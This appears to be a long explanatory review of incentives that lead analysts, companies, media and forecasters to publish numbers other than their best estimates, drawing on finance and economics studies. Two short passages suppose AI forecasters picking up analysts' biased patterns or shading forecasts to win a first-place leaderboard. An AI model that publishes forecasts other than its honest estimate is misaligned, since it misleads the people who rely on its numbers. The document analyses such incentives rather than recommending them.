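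The high-then-low pattern had a modest effect on job security. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pattern lowered an analyst's annual risk of losing their job, which averaged 15%, by about one percentage point. A one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy lowered it by about four points. Some of accuracy's apparent effect may be due to the pattern, because the high-then-low analysts were also more accurate. The pattern also helped analysts at brokers with no investment bank, so underwriting cannot be the whole explanation.

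Ke and Yu also tried a measure of optimism relative to the consensus, like Hong and Kubik's, and found that optimists were more likely to lose their jobs. The two results may be compatible, because optimism could help an analyst get a better job without preventing dismissal from the current one. In Ke and Yu's data, about 14% of analysts left the database in a year, while only 1.2% moved from a large broker to a small one, so their result is mostly about leaving the profession. Hong and Kubik studied analysts who stayed in it. It is also hard to know how many of the analysts who left did so by choice.

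Pleasing managers can make forecasts less accurate. Companies often give guidance, a public indication of what they expect to earn. Feng and McVay (2010) found that before a company sold new shares, analysts gave its guidance more weight than the guidance's credibility and usefulness justified. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks were more successful in winning the underwriting business.

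Analysts can keep an earnings forecast low without misleading their own clients. Researchers quoted by Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts put good news in the text of their reports and in their target prices for the shares, while leaving the earnings forecast low enough for the company to beat. The broker's paying clients could read the whole report, but other investors saw only the published forecast and got a skewed figure. Complaints from those other investors do the broker little harm.

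### Could the analysts be sincere?

Forecasts can be too high on average even if every analyst reports an honest best estimate. Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 a share, and it then earns $1.00. If the two most pessimistic analysts stop covering the company, the average of the remaining forecasts is $1.10. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) cites earlier work showing that analysts tend to cover companies they view favorably. This selection could explain much of the early optimism, but it does not explain why the remaining analysts' final forecasts would be too low.

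The other innocent explanation is that analysts, like the people in the income survey described earlier, may not be forecasting the mean. Companies sometimes report very large losses, for example after writing down the value of a failed acquisition. If a company has a 90% chance of earning $1.00 a share and a 10% chance of losing $4.00, the median result is $1.00 but the mean is $0.50. An analyst who always forecasts the median will be exactly right nine times out of ten, but the forecasts will still be too high by $0.50 on average.

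If analysts forecast the median, results should come in above the forecast about as often as below it, so the median error should be close to zero. Richardson and colleagues found instead that the median forecast was too high early on and, from 1992, too low just before the announcement. Analysts who forecast the single most likely result might forecast too high more often than too low, because that result can be higher than the median when large losses are possible. But they would have no obvious reason to start forecasting too low just before the announcement.

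Skewed results may matter more for the size of the early error, which varies greatly between companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *How an Excess of Stock Analyst Optimism Lands on Companies Least Deserving* describes a study by Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov of 2,640 US companies between 1986 and 2016. Analysts' forecasts were about 50% too high for the fifth of companies with the most optimistic forecasts, and less than 1% too high for the fifth with the least optimistic. The researchers formed these groups by comparing forecasts with actual earnings, so companies that had bad luck would tend to fall into the most optimistic group. But if luck were the only cause, forecasts for the least optimistic group should have been well below actual earnings. The most optimistic forecasts often went to companies in financial distress, which are also the most likely to report a sudden large loss.

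Malmendier and Shanthikumar devised a better test of whether analysts' optimism is sincere, which compares their earnings forecasts with their recommendations to buy, hold or sell a stock. The two have different audiences. In trading data from 1993 to 2002, small traders followed the recommendations but not changes in the forecasts, while large traders followed the forecasts and discounted the recommendations, tending to sell when an analyst said "hold". A sincerely optimistic analyst should be optimistic in both, but one who wants to please the company and attract small investors without losing the respect of institutions should inflate only the recommendation.

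Analysts whose employer had underwritten the company's shares (affiliated analysts) behaved more like the second kind. Their recommendations were above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were lower on average. The affiliated analysts with the most favourable recommendations also had the lowest forecasts, whereas among other analysts favourable recommendations went with high forecasts, as they would if the analysts simply believed in the company. Affiliated analysts were also more likely to make a final forecast that the company could beat.

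This is the strongest evidence that some analysts deliberately shade their forecasts, because sincere optimism would have pushed both numbers up. But it applies only to affiliated analysts, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that sincere optimism may also contribute. For the unaffiliated majority, selection is still a plausible cause of the early optimism.

### What the Global Settlement changed

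US regulators acted on two of the incentives in the early 2000s. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, stopped companies from giving important private information to selected analysts. Ke and Yu believed this information was the reward analysts were seeking, and their data end just before the rule began. They cite another study in which analysts who upgraded a stock became more accurate than those who downgraded it, but only before the rule.

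The second set of reforms dealt with investment banking. Rules introduced in 2002 limited communication between bankers and analysts and stopped banks from basing an analyst's pay on particular deals. In 2003, the Global Settlement, a $1.4 billion agreement between regulators and large investment banks, required further separation between bankers and analysts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, also began requiring analysts to certify that their reports reflected their personal views.

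Lehmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that these reforms reduced the influence of investment banking. But banking was probably never the only cause of the optimism. Hong and Kubik found that an analyst's employer had recently underwritten only about 3% of the stocks the analyst covered. An earlier version of *Broker Trading Volume* quotes a research review that found "at best mixed evidence" for the banking explanation. The reforms left trading commissions in place, and these became more important as banking brought in less money.

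Lehmer and colleagues tested whether commissions still rewarded optimism, using daily trading volumes for 18 large brokers from 2011 to 2015. They measured each broker's share of the trading in a stock around the time its analyst published a forecast. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised that share by 1.1% of its average. A broker that usually handled 5% of the trading would therefore handle about 5.06%. The same move in accuracy raised the share by 1.3%, and accuracy in the previous year raised it by 2.2%.

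Commissions therefore rewarded accuracy at least as much as optimism. Analysts whose optimistic forecasts had brought in more trade became more optimistic the following year, but those whose accurate forecasts had brought in more trade did not become more accurate. Lehmer and colleagues suggest that this is because raising a forecast takes almost no effort, while making it more accurate takes more.

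Analysts who changed brokers took some of their trading volume with them, which suggests that the trading depended on the analyst. Those who generated less were more likely to move to a smaller or lower-status broker, which suggests that employers cared about it. The effects of each forecast are small, and Lehmer and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to prove that a conflict of interest influenced an individual analyst. European rules known as MiFID II tried to address the problem more directly by requiring fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. That removes a reward for optimism, but some investors argued that it would also make good research harder to reward.

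An AI system that forecasts earnings has no career to protect, but if developers train it to imitate analysts' past forecasts, it may learn to make early forecasts too high and late ones too low. A broker that depends on commissions would also have a reason to choose the model whose forecasts produced the most trading. Both points are inferences from the human evidence. They would be fairly easy to test, since companies report their earnings every quarter, but the tester would have to score early and late forecasts separately.

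### Projections by companies going public

Companies have an even more direct interest in forecasts of their own results, particularly when they are selling themselves to investors. The clearest recent examples come from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC is a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private company to merge with. The merger gives the private company a listing without the usual initial public offering (IPO).

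The organisers of a SPAC, called sponsors, usually have 18 to 24 months to complete a merger, and their payment, typically 20% of the SPAC's shares, depends on it. *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) cites an estimate that sponsors were on average $51 million ahead a year after a merger. A sponsor can make money even if the shares fall, so it has little reason to challenge a flattering projection that might persuade shareholders to approve the deal.

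The law also seemed to treat these projections leniently. A 1995 US statute gives companies a "safe harbour" from lawsuits over forward-looking statements, unless they knew the statements were false. It excludes traditional IPOs, and companies going public that way usually leave projections out, but lawyers generally assumed it covered SPAC mergers.

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022) examined SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021 and found that 80% of the companies gave projections, reaching four years ahead on average. Established public companies rarely share their expectations more than a year or two ahead, according to the researchers' summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Among companies whose later revenue was known, only 35% met or beat their projections. Projected revenue growth was about three times what comparable companies achieved.

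The 35% figure alone does not establish bias. Young companies occasionally grow enormously, which pulls the mean above the median, so companies could fall short of an unbiased forecast of the mean more than half the time. The comparison with other companies' growth is stronger evidence, though it depends on how similar those companies were. After the merger, when the deal no longer depended on projections, companies published them less often, at about the same rate as the comparison companies.

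Dambra and colleagues collected investor presentations from 480 SPAC mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022. Among companies that projected at least two years of revenue, the median projected growth was 39% a year, which would multiply revenue by 3.7 in four years. Each extra ten percentage points of projected annual growth was associated with an additional share return of about 0.3% around the announcement. Individual investors bought more of the shares when projected growth was higher, but institutions showed no consistent response.

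Over the next year, the shares of companies with higher projections did worse than those of similar companies. The companies with higher projections were also more likely to face lawsuits alleging false or misleading statements, so the safe harbour gave less protection than its reputation suggested. Dambra and colleagues warn that other differences between the companies may explain these results. They found too few similar companies with modest projections to use as matches.

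The SEC (2024) adopted new rules for SPACs and their projections on 24 January 2024. DLA Piper's *SEC adopts final rules relating to special purpose acquisition companies, shell companies* (2024) reports that the vote was three to two and that the aim was to bring the rules for SPAC mergers closer to those for ordinary IPOs. On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed making it easier for public companies to sell new shares (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, 2026, *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*). Companies listed through a SPAC would be able to use a simpler registration form on the same terms as other companies (Ervine, 2026, *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal Would Help De-SPAC Companies*). This would help them raise money after the merger, although some special restrictions on reselling their shares would remain.

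## Why would a forecaster publish something other than its best estimate?

An analyst whose bank is selling a company's shares has an obvious reason to forecast high earnings. Forecasters with no stake in the outcome can also gain by shading their estimates. People may blame them more for one kind of error than for another, their audience may like some answers better than others, they may want to look well informed, or a prize may go only to the forecaster who comes closest. These motives push forecasts in different directions, so a forecaster's record of errors gives some evidence of which motive affected the forecasts.

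### Unequal blame

Suppose viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about an unexpectedly dry day. A simple way to model this is to multiply the forecaster's Brier penalty by *w* whenever it rains. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and publishes *f*, then

expected penalty = *wp*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

This is lowest when *wp*(1 − *f*) equals (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives

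*f* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1, both errors cost the same and the best report is *p*. If *w* is larger, the best report is higher than *p*. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of rain by *w*. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, so a forecaster with a *w* of 4.75 would publish odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. That is about the size of The Weather Channel's best-known error. The same forecaster would shade other beliefs like this:

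| Belief | 1% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 5% | 20% | 54% | 76% | 88% | 98% |

With a *w* of 4.75, forecasts exceed beliefs most in the middle of the scale, where a belief of 31% becomes a forecast of 68%. A forecast of 60% would come from a belief of only 24%, so it should have rained after about a quarter of The Weather Channel's 60% forecasts. But its same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so constant unequal blame can't be the whole explanation.

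Viewers may blame a forecaster less for rain they were warned about. Those who hear a 60% chance of rain may not complain when it rains, while those who hear 5% leave their umbrellas at home. The forecaster would then have a reason to raise a forecast of 5% but not one of 60%. This explanation fits the record better, although testing it would require counting complaints as well as rainy days.

Elliott and colleagues suggested that economic forecasts may be biased because forecasters treat errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other. This explanation is simpler than strategic behaviour because it requires no assumptions about rivals or the audience's beliefs. But it is easy to fit after the fact, since some value of *w* can account for almost any single biased forecast. A more useful test is to check whether the same *w* fits forecasts across the whole scale, and no single value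 fits The Weather Channel's forecasts that way.

A forecast that errs towards rain protects people who would rather carry an umbrella for nothing than get soaked. Most people would, so a provider might defend this kind of shading as a service, but people's costs differ. A precaution is worth taking when the chance of rain is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A commuter who minds getting wet ten times as much as carrying an umbrella should carry one when the chance is above 10%. A house painter who would lose $200 by staying at home and $500 if rain ruined the work should stay at home only when the chance is above 40%.

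The commuter carries an umbrella unnecessarily if the forecaster publishes 20% when the true chance is 5%, and the painter loses a day's pay if it publishes 54% when the true chance is 20%. Both had already allowed for their own losses, and the forecaster then adjusted the number for somebody else's. Each could have made the right choice with the forecaster's best estimate. They could recover that estimate by dividing the published odds by *w*, but only if they knew *w* and it never changed.

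### Audiences that like to hear they are right

Some audiences prefer a particular answer whatever the outcome. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled newspapers whose readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. In the model, readers hold a belief *b*, the newspaper receives data *d*, and it publishes *n*. Readers dislike distance between the report and the data, but they also dislike distance between the report and their own belief. A newspaper that wants to charge as much as possible chooses *n* to minimise

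*c*(*n* − *d*)² + *k*(*n* − *b*)²

where *c* is how much readers dislike slant and *k* is how much they dislike contradiction. The answer is a weighted average of the data and the belief:

*n* = (*cd* + *kb*) / (*c* + *k*)

Suppose readers expect the economy to grow by 3% and the data point to 1%. If readers dislike inaccurate reports as much as they dislike reports that contradict their expectations, a newspaper's most profitable report is 2%. If readers want only information, the newspaper reports 1%.

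Competition doesn't eliminate slant. When all readers share a belief, two rival newspapers slant as much as a single one would, but charge less. When readers disagree, the newspapers slant towards opposite extremes. Someone who reads both can average out the errors, but most readers take only one. Applied to forecasts, the model predicts errors towards what the audience already believes, so forecasts could be too high in one market and too low in another.

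A newspaper can slant without publishing anything false. Mullainathan and Shleifer give the example of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, which one newspaper could headline with recession fears and another with a coming turnaround. A forecaster who publishes a number has less room for this, because it can't slant a number by leaving facts out. But it takes many outcomes to show that a stated probability was wrong, so a slanted number can last a long time.

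The model depends on readers wanting confirmation. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested this in *The Demand for News* with about 5,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In one experiment, participants read that official analysts expected a $15 minimum wage to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half then learned that the *Boston Herald* had reported both figures, and the other half that it had reported only the job losses. Both statements were true because they described different articles. A second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan and an article that left out the figure favourable to Republicans. Afterwards, everyone could sign up for a newsletter featuring the newspaper's articles on economic policy.

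When the omission favoured the right, sign-ups among Biden voters fell by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%, while those among Trump voters hardly changed. When it favoured the left, sign-ups among Trump voters fell by 5.2 points, from 19.1%, and the smaller fall among Biden voters could have been due to chance. Voters on both sides recognised the one-sided reporting as less accurate, so if they had cared only about accuracy, they would have turned away from both kinds of bias. But neither group's demand rose significantly when the bias favoured its own side. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the wish for accuracy and the wish for confirmation mattered about equally. The wish for confirmation is probably easier to find in political news than in many other settings, since a voter loses little by being misinformed, whereas a farmer with a crop to harvest has more reason to want an accurate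 rain forecast.

Evaluators can also get agreeable answers without wanting them. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for the chance that a product will succeed. The outcome is years away, so the manager judges the analyst by comparing the answer with their own rough estimate. An analyst who believes the chance is 40%, but suspects the manager's estimate is 60%, will look better by saying 50%. The manager then takes the answer as independent support for their estimate, even though the analyst moved the answer toward it.

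### Looking well informed

The manager's method makes some sense, because a good forecaster is more likely than a bad one to agree with a sensible prior view. Chopra and colleagues describe a 2006 model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in which readers care only about accuracy but are unsure which sources are accurate. These readers give more credit to sources that agree with them.

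Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a merger will go through, and thinks a commentator is equally likely to be someone who is always right or someone who guesses by tossing a coin. The reader would expect a commentator who is always right to predict the merger 80% of the time, and one who guesses to predict it 50% of the time. If the commentator predicts the merger, the reader's confidence that the commentator is always right therefore rises from 50% to 62%, and if the commentator predicts that it will fail, that confidence falls to 29%. A commentator whose reputation depended on this judgement alone would always predict the merger.

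Checking forecasts against outcomes reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that a forecaster may gain by publishing something other than its best estimate even when the audience later learns the truth and uses it to judge the forecaster's ability.

Suppose public information suggests that the economy will grow by 2%, while a forecaster's own research points to 4%. The two are about equally reliable, so the forecaster's best estimate is 3%. If the forecaster publishes 3%, an audience that trusts it to be honest can work out that its research pointed to 4%. If growth then turns out to be 3%, as the forecaster expects, the research will look wrong by a percentage point. If the forecaster publishes 2.5% instead, the audience will infer that the research pointed to 3%, which matches the growth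 the forecaster expects. The 2.5% forecast is less accurate, but it makes the forecaster's research look better.

This works only while the audience is naive. Ottaviani and Sørensen also worked out the equilibrium, in which the audience knows the forecasters' strategy and no forecaster can gain by changing it. In equilibrium, forecasters can't credibly report an exact figure. They can reveal roughly whether their research came out above or below the public expectation, but not by how much. Their forecasts are no longer shaded in a predictable direction, but they are vaguer than honest ones, so the audience still loses information.

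Reputation pulls a forecast towards the common view only under certain conditions. If there is no public information for the audience to subtract from the forecast, the forecaster has no reason to shade it. Reputation can also push forecasts away from the common view when forecasters know how good they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) point out in *Reputational cheap talk* that abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, because they have better reason to depart from the public view. If the audience expects honest best estimates, an extreme forecast therefore suggests ability, so experts exaggerate. Forecasters who are unsure of their ability have more to fear from an extreme forecast, because it could easily come from bad information.

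In a yes-or-no version of the model, forecasters report honestly as long as the public view is not too confident. Suppose a forecaster's private information is right 70% of the time. If the public puts the chance of an event between 30% and 70%, the forecaster does best to report what that information suggests. If the public puts it at 80% and the private information points to no, the event is still 63% likely, so the forecaster is more likely to look right by saying yes. Forecasters are therefore least likely to reveal private information when it contradicts a confident consensus, which is when it would surprise the audience most.

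### A laboratory test

This theory is hard to test on real forecasters because researchers rarely know what private information the forecasters had. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem with an experiment at Bocconi University in Milan, using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The core stood for the outcome, and the shell was the reporter's private information about it. The shell always matched the core if the ball came from the informative urn, but its colour was unrelated to the core's if the ball came from the uninformative urn. The computer picked one of the two urns with equal probability, and neither the reporter nor the evaluator knew which.

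The reporter saw a ball's shell and told the evaluator its colour. To keep things simple, reporters had to tell the truth about a blue shell but could say "blue" when they had seen orange. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more the higher this estimate was, while the evaluator was paid for accuracy.

In some rounds, 60% of the cores in each urn were blue, and in others 80% were. With the 60% mix, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is probably orange too, so honesty can be an equilibrium, and so can lying if evaluators expect it. With the 80% mix, the core is still 57% likely to be blue after an orange shell, and reporters do better by lying whatever evaluators believe.

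Once they had some practice, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time with the 60% mix and 37% of the time with the 80% mix. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but individual reporters followed the theory less closely. About 41% lied most of the time with both mixes, and 30% were mostly truthful with both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% were mostly truthful with the 60% mix and mostly lied with the 80% mix.

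Reporters who lied with the 60% mix would have done slightly better by being honest, given how the evaluators behaved. They may have lied because they were uncertain about the evaluators. In a separate version, a computer played the evaluator and always assumed that reports were honest. Truthfulness then rose by 17 percentage points with the 60% mix, to about two-thirds, but stayed about the same with the 80% mix. When the computer instead started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators.

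The human evaluators also made a mistake. With the 80% mix, reporters lied more often, so evaluators should have given less weight to whether a "blue" report was right, but they gave it more. After a wrong "blue" report, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. This reduced the reward for lying, but not by enough to make honesty the better strategy.

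The experiment is good evidence that a wish to look well informed can make people misreport, and that they do it more when the expected answer is obvious. It is weaker evidence of how far a professional forecaster would move a published probability away from their best estimate, because the reporters could only name one of two colours and lie in one direction.

### When only the winner counts

A contest can reward a forecaster for publishing something other than its best estimate. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and a prize goes to the one with the best Brier score on that single question. If they all say 70%, they tie, and each has a 1 in 11 chance of the prize. If one of them says 71% instead, it wins outright if the event happens, so its chance of the prize rises to 70%. Its expected Brier score worsens by 0.01², or 0.0001.

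The others won't stay at 70% for long. If the event happens, the highest forecast wins, and if it doesn't, the lowest one does, so anyone in the middle has no chance. They can settle with eight forecasters saying 100% and three saying 0%. Each of the eight then has an 8.75% chance of the prize and each of the three has a 10% chance, and nobody can do better by switching. All eleven still believe the probability is 70%, but none publishes it. The average forecast is 73%, which is still a fairly good estimate. A leaderboard for AI forecasters that rewarded only first place on a few questions would create the same incentive.

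*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) presents a model of this kind for economists. Regular users of forecasts consider a forecaster's whole record, but occasional users choose whoever did best last time. Forecasters' pay therefore depends partly on their average accuracy and partly on the publicity from being exactly right, which they share with anyone else who made the same forecast. If only accuracy counts, they all publish the mean, but if only publicity counts, their forecasts have the same distribution as the possible outcomes. In that case, 10% of forecasters predict an outcome that has a 10% chance, even though they all agree on which outcome is most likely.

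Economic forecasters get publicity for ranking first in accuracy, while the press has shown little interest in who came last. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner in honour of its most accurate forecaster, and *Business Week* printed the winner's photograph. When President Clinton nominated the forecaster Laurence Meyer to the Federal Reserve's board in 1996, newspapers noted that Meyer's firm had twice produced the newsletter's most accurate forecast.

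To test the model, Laster and colleagues took 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from the newsletter, made in December for the following year. They expected independent forecasters, who live by publicity, to stray furthest from the consensus. They expected industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, to stay closest. The results matched:

| Forecaster's employer | Average distance from the consensus (percentage points) |
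|---|---|
| Independent forecasting firm | 0.82 |
| Securities firm | 0.52 |
| Econometric modelling firm | 0.43 |
| Bank | 0.41 |
| Industrial company | 0.37 |

Independent forecasters also made the largest errors. That fits the model, but they may simply have been less skilled or had less information. Stronger evidence is that they could have been more accurate by copying the consensus, which anyone could read in the newsletter. Over the whole period, it beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Forecasters who didn't copy it either wanted something besides accuracy or were overconfident in their own judgement, and we can't tell which from these data. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in distance, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

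Forecasts from each of the five types of employer in the table were on average within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus, so the errors did not favour an industry's own interests.

### Herding or standing out?

Most professional forecasters care about both their general reputation and the prize for coming first. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two motives in one model. In the earlier example, public information suggests growth of 2%, the forecaster's research suggests 4%, and the forecaster's best estimate is 3%. To look well informed, the forecaster could publish 2.5%. In a pure contest with many similar rivals, the model's equilibrium forecast is about 3.2%, because moving slightly above 3% hardly changes the chance of being exactly right but noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would share the prize. A forecaster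 with both motives publishes 3% only if their effects cancel exactly.

The evidence on which motive is stronger is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which stock analysts gave their own information too much weight, as a contest would encourage, and one study of buy and sell recommendations that found herding towards the consensus. They also cite findings that less experienced analysts herd more. This could be because those analysts still have to build a reputation.

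Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, proposed a sharper test. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too little weight to information that everyone has and too much to their own, while one who wants to fit in should do the reverse. They applied the test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict the US economy each quarter. The forecasters put too little weight on the previous round's consensus, which all of them had seen, and too much on the rest of their information. The survey is anonymous, which ought to remove any gain from standing out, but Gemmi and Valchev argue that the participants also contribute to surveys that name them and save effort by submitting the same numbers to both.

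They then ran the test on forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff, which cover the same variables but remain confidential for five years, and did not find the bias. This is close to ideal evidence for shading, because the error disappeared when the reward for it did. But the two groups also differ in other ways. The Federal Reserve's forecasts come from one large staff, whose members may correct each other's overconfidence before a forecast is final. A better test would compare public and confidential forecasts by the same people.

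Broer and Kohlhas, however, found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that the survey's forecasts of output and inflation gave too much weight to both public and private information, which doesn't fit a simple wish to stand out. Gemmi and Valchev attribute the difference in findings to their own focus on the surprising part of public news. Eva and Winkler argue more broadly that many of the biases researchers find in forecast surveys would not have helped anyone predict later errors. If so, some of these patterns may be accidents of the period studied, and incentives would not be needed to explain them.

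### When honesty is the best strategy

Forecasters shade their forecasts for reputation only if their audience tries to infer their ability from those forecasts. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's baseline case, the audience rewards forecasters only for keeping their errors small, and the honest forecast is best. That rule is hard to stick to, because someone who wants to hire the best forecaster has good reason to ask how much of each forecast was the forecaster's own work. Forecasters who expect that question will shade their forecasts. They are more likely to be honest if the audience commits in advance to scoring forecasts as published.

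Meloso and colleagues identify two conditions for honest reporting when the audience can't commit. Forecasters must be confident that their private information will prove right even when it contradicts the expected answer, which requires a subject with plenty of uncertainty. Their reputation must also depend strongly on whether they were right, which normally requires an audience that trusts them to report honestly. Expert forecasts are therefore more trustworthy on open questions than on questions where almost everyone already agrees.

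Contests are easier to fix in principle. A sponsor can pay each forecaster a fixed fee minus an amount proportional to that forecaster's own Brier score. The eleven forecasters who believe 70% would then have no reason to move to 71% to break a tie, because their pay wouldn't depend on how the others score.

A penalty for inaccuracy won't fully stop a provider from shading its forecasts, or moving them away from its best estimate, if shading brings in money. Suppose the provider gains *r* for each unit of shading, for example through happier customers, and loses *k* for each unit by which its expected Brier score worsens. Shading by *d* worsens that score by *d*², so it brings in *rd* and costs *kd*², and the most profitable amount of shading is *r*/(2*k*). If each percentage point of shading is worth $100 in sales (so *r* is $10,000) and *k* is $100,000, the provider does best to shade by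 five points. Doubling the penalty cuts this to two and a half points, but no finite penalty of this kind cuts it to zero, because the gain from a small enough amount of shading always exceeds the loss.

A fixed cost for any shading would work better. In this example, shading the forecast by five points brings in $500 and costs $250 in accuracy, for a profit of $250. If any departure from the best estimate also cost the provider a fixed amount above $250, for example because an auditor could compare the published number with the internal one, the honest forecast would be the most profitable.

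## Do audiences notice and punish a miscalibrated forecaster?

Customers could make misreporting unprofitable by abandoning forecasters whose numbers turn out wrong. In experiments, people turn against an overconfident adviser when the errors are obvious and free to see. When checking takes money or effort, many people don't bother, and the more confident adviser has more influence whether or not the confidence is justified. Nearly all of this research is about overconfident advisers. A forecaster who biases forecasts in one direction, for example by always adding a little to the chance of rain, is probably harder to catch.

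### Confidence attracts customers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that the advisers assessed 24 stocks and that both got roughly the same number right. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. They also tended to think that this adviser knew more and had been right more often.

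A hypothetical example shows why the mistake is easy to make. Suppose both advisers pick the right direction for the same 18 of 24 stocks, but one is always 75% sure and the other is always 95% sure. The first is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, 0.188 against 0.228. But the overconfident adviser was closer to the outcome on the 18 stocks they got right, and further from it on only six. A casual observer may count 18 wins against six losses and overlook that the losses are much bigger than the wins.

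More thoughtful customers may also favor overconfidence. Price and Stone found signs that students who enjoyed effortful thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation left little doubt. Both findings could be right, because enjoying thought and stopping to reflect are different traits.

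Competition between advisers seems to make overconfidence worse. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell their advice. They were more overconfident when they had rivals than when each was paired with a single customer. A 2009 *New Scientist* report on Moore's work, reprinted in the Crossing Wall Street blog post *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned money for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, knowing how confident each adviser was but not what weight each had chosen.

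More confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers punished errors by tending to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this.

A forecaster who sounds more certain than a rival can lose that advantage by predicting a worse outcome. In *Examining the tradeoff between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) asked 144 people to imagine owning a small clothing business and choosing between two sales analysts, one 80% certain of a forecast and the other 76% certain. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the more certain analyst. The average was 6.6 when the more certain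 analyst predicted the higher growth, 5% rather than 1%. When that analyst predicted the lower growth, the average fell to 5.3, which was not clearly different from indifference. The gap in certainty was only four percentage points, so a larger one might have preserved more of the preference for the more certain analyst.

Stavrova and Evans also asked people to take the role of analyst. These participants favoured forecasting methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable results, and they overestimated how much clients preferred optimism to confidence. Forecasters may therefore make their forecasts more optimistic than their clients want. If so, a provider could publish forecasts without this bias and lose fewer customers than it fears.

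### When people can see the errors

Confidence can backfire after a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with courtroom testimony. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two studies. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. They believed a witness who was absolutely sure more than one who admitted doubt, but if the witness was wrong about when a thief left a room, they believed the confident witness less. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been wrong about something else that day, they believed the unconfident one more.

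The same researchers suggest that people assume confidence is justified until they see evidence about whether it is. In a later paper by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people believed witnesses whose confidence matched their accuracy, which is a rough form of calibration. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness people believed.

It is not obvious why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser while these readers turned against the overconfident witness. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that errors were simply easier to notice in the witness studies. To find out, they asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate weights from photographs that showed only the head and shoulders. Each participant had an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident in a ten-pound range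 and others were about 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated the adviser's credibility out of 5:

| Adviser's confidence | Right every time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confident advisers lost more credibility when they were wrong, but an adviser's confidence had little effect on participants' own estimates. Participants with accurate advisers moved their estimates 84% of the way to the advice on average, and those with inaccurate advisers moved theirs 54%.

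In a second study, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easy it was to learn whether the adviser had been right. Some participants found out for free, some never found out, and some could pay one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most they could earn on a photograph was two. This is how far they moved towards the advice on average:

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
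|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63%* |
| For one ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

*Difference from the confident adviser not statistically significant.

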